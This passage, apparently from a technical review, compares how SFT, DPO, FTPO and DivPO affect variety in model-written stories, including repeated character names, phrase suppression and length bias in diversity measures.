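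Across 500 story prompts, the average distance between stories was 0.54 for the base model. It fell to 0.28 after SFT and 0.23 after DPO in the Instruct models, and to 0.24 and 0.21 in the Think models. By a related measure, 16 stories from a finished model had about as much variety as 2.6 entirely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. But wording became more varied, so the finished models were telling similar stories in different words. GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, which suggests that some of the lost variety was bad writing.

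Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO removed little variety from the Think models because SFT had left little to remove. They argue that the chosen and rejected responses were so similar that the gradients were small, which is plausible. They also write that the gradient grows with the gap in implicit reward, but the weight $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as that gap grows.

The prompts are for short stories, and the embedding model processes only the first 384 tokens by default, so it would miss similar endings in longer stories. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) also tracks changes in fiction across the base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning stages of one model family. It notes that most studies of creative writing compare a base model with a single finished model, which cannot show how much each stage contributed.

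### The same names in different stories

Names are the easiest form of sameness to count. In 2,000 stories by gemma-3-12b, *Antislop* found the name "Elara" about 85,500 times as often as in human writing. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models. If name $i$ belongs to $c_i$ of the $N$ named characters in a set of stories, the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name is

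$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

This probability averaged 7.3% with ordinary prompts. At that rate, ten stories with one named character each would contain about three matching pairs.

Forbidding a list of common names did not solve the problem, because the models began to overuse other names. The share of their names that appear in civil registries also fell by more than half. In a better method, the model wrote each story with placeholders and then proposed five sets of names. A program chose among them, avoiding names that were already frequent in the model's stories. This reduced the probability of a match to 0.4% and name clashes within a story from 4.3% to 0.2%.

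The study did not test DPO, and its case against preference training rests on earlier work, including Liu's. It also cites research tracing a recurring story about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, so some habits may come directly from the examples. The study's own stories have only about two named characters each and are probably short. A novel needs dozens of names, and those already used are in the model's context, so the rate of clashes could be quite different.

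### Preferences at the first token of a phrase

*Antislop* introduces Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO) to make a model use particular phrases less. A program compares the model's stories with human writing and lists the most overused words and phrases. Whenever a listed phrase appears as the model writes more stories, the program returns to the start of the phrase and looks for other plausible tokens.

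Each such point supplies a training example. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token is "Elara" and the chosen ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Let $z$ be the raw score that the model gives a token, and let $\Delta_c=z_c-z_r$ be the lead of chosen token $c$ over the rejected token $r$. The preference part of the loss is

$$\frac{\sum_c w_c\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\delta-\Delta_c}\big)}{\sum_c w_c},\qquad w_c=\min\!\left(1,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\delta-\Delta_c}{\delta}\right)\right)$$

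The required lead $\delta$ is 2 by default, which makes a chosen token about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one. When a chosen token reaches this lead, its weight $w_c$ falls to zero and training stops trying to increase the lead. Two other terms penalise changes from the reference model's scores. One lets the scores of the chosen and rejected tokens change by a certain amount without penalty, and the other keeps the scores of the rest of the vocabulary close to their reference values.

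In one test, effectively removing the cut-off raised suppression of the listed phrases from 84.5% to 98.2%, but writing quality fell from 67.9 to 19.6 out of 100.

The next table compares FTPO with DPO at a beta of 0.1 on the same single-token preferences, for gemma-3-12b and lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases. GPT-5 rated writing quality. The last column gives Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of stories of about 30,000 tokens that gemma-3-12b wrote over several turns.

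| Training | Phrases suppressed (%) | Writing quality | Word variety | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 67.8 | 100 | 51.3 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4 | 68.9 | 101.1 | 47.5 |
| FTPO, 4,000 phrases | 90.2 | 67.3 | 97.7 | 49.4 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4 | 67.5 | 95.1 | 52.3 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0 | 63.0 | 91.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO, 4,000 phrases | 80.6 | 58.2 | 81.9 | 34.8 |
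| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4 | 54.6 | 73.9 | 26.9 |

*Antislop* reports that FTPO lowers writing quality by less than 1%. That holds for the general rating, but the FTPO model trained on 2,000 phrases scored 7% lower on long stories. Models trained with DPO scored 7–19% lower on the general rating and 29–48% lower on long stories. The two ratings use different judges and criteria, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but repetition and other faults probably did build up over the longer texts. None of the other experiments on variety described here tested outputs this long.

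Each DPO pair in the comparison had only one rejected and one chosen token, so the comparison does not test ordinary DPO on whole texts. The choice of beta also accounts for part of FTPO's advantage, since DPO did much less damage at a beta of 1.0, though it suppressed fewer phrases.

FTPO suits long texts in one respect, because each label applies to a known token, so the length of the story doesn't weaken it. But it can only discourage phrases that a program can recognise, so it can't discourage a stock plot. The suppression rate counts only listed phrases, so it would not reveal new favourites like those that followed the ban on names. Training towards several alternatives at once may reduce the risk of new favourites.

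FTPO also makes a phrase less likely the first time it appears, when it may be harmless. To reduce repetition within a text, a developer could create training examples only where the phrase has already appeared. This would teach the model to consider what it has already written, though no one appears to have tested it.

### Variety in the choice of pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but selects different pairs from the responses a reward model has scored. It takes the most unusual of the good responses as the chosen one and the most typical of the poor responses as the rejected one, instead of pairing the best with the worst. A setting $\rho$ sets the score cutoffs for good and poor. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.16 and $\rho$ is 30%, good responses score at least 0.142 and poor ones at most 0.118.

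Lanchantin and colleagues tested three ways to measure how unusual a response is: its probability under the model, the frequency of its words, and a language model's judgment. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a fictional person's first name, birthplace and occupation. Distinct first names made up 30.5% of valid answers before training, 23.0% after DPO and 11.6% after online DPO. Online training can reinforce a loss of variety because the model trains on its own increasingly uniform output. With pairs chosen by word frequency, DivPO raised the share of distinct names to 49.7% offline and 52.0% online.

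DivPO's best-known result is a 74.6% increase in "story diversity" over DPO, with a 6.4% lower reward. The "stories" in that experiment were lists of five keywords for a given title. Lanchantin and colleagues also had the original Llama model turn the keywords into one-paragraph stories. Sixteen stories for a title contained 708 distinct words on average with keywords from the DPO model and 814 with keywords from DivPO at the same setting, an increase of 15%, with a 2.3% lower reward.

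DivPO would need changes for long drafts. The keyword experiments used 100 responses per prompt, which for 10,000-word texts would take 1.3 million tokens per prompt. With only four drafts, as in LongWriter, there would often be just one good draft to choose from. Probability is also a poor measure of originality when drafts differ in length, because longer texts are less probable. The least probable good draft would often be the longest, so DPO would train the model to write more. Averaging the log-probability over tokens, as Lanchantin and colleagues did for the fictional people, would avoid this.

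Features of the story itself may be a better basis for choosing pairs. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses them as rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge model identifies the genre, style, tone and named entities of several stories written for the same prompt. Stories that add variety to the group receive an extra reward if they meet a minimum quality standard, and a length penalty keeps stories from becoming shorter. After additional pretraining on fiction, the method raised diversity measures by more than 9% on average compared with other methods. The experiments covered only short stories, but a developer could similarly label the plots and tones of long drafts to select DPO pairs.

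### Measuring variety at different lengths

Many measures of variety change with length even when the style stays the same. As a text grows, common words recur, so the number of distinct words rises while their proportion of the text falls. A model that writes longer answers after DPO can therefore look more varied by the first measure and less varied by the second. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite research showing that common diversity measures favour short texts. The five-keyword experiment avoids this problem because every response has the same length, but length can still affect the count of distinct words in the paragraph stories.

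Karouzos and colleagues divide the number of distinct words and phrases by the number expected from random draws. The correction is weak because it assumes every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. For a text of 8,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the expected number of distinct tokens is about 7,700, so dividing by it gives nearly the same result as dividing by 8,000.

The name-matching probability doesn't have this bias, since its expected value is the same for 100 characters as for 10,000. *Antislop* uses a combined score that includes the proportion of distinct words in a moving 500-token window. A fixed window removes the effect of total length, but a phrase that recurs every 2,000 words never appears twice in the same window. To detect such repetition in a fifty-page text, a developer would need to count recurring phrases across the whole text and compare the result with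 human texts of the same length.
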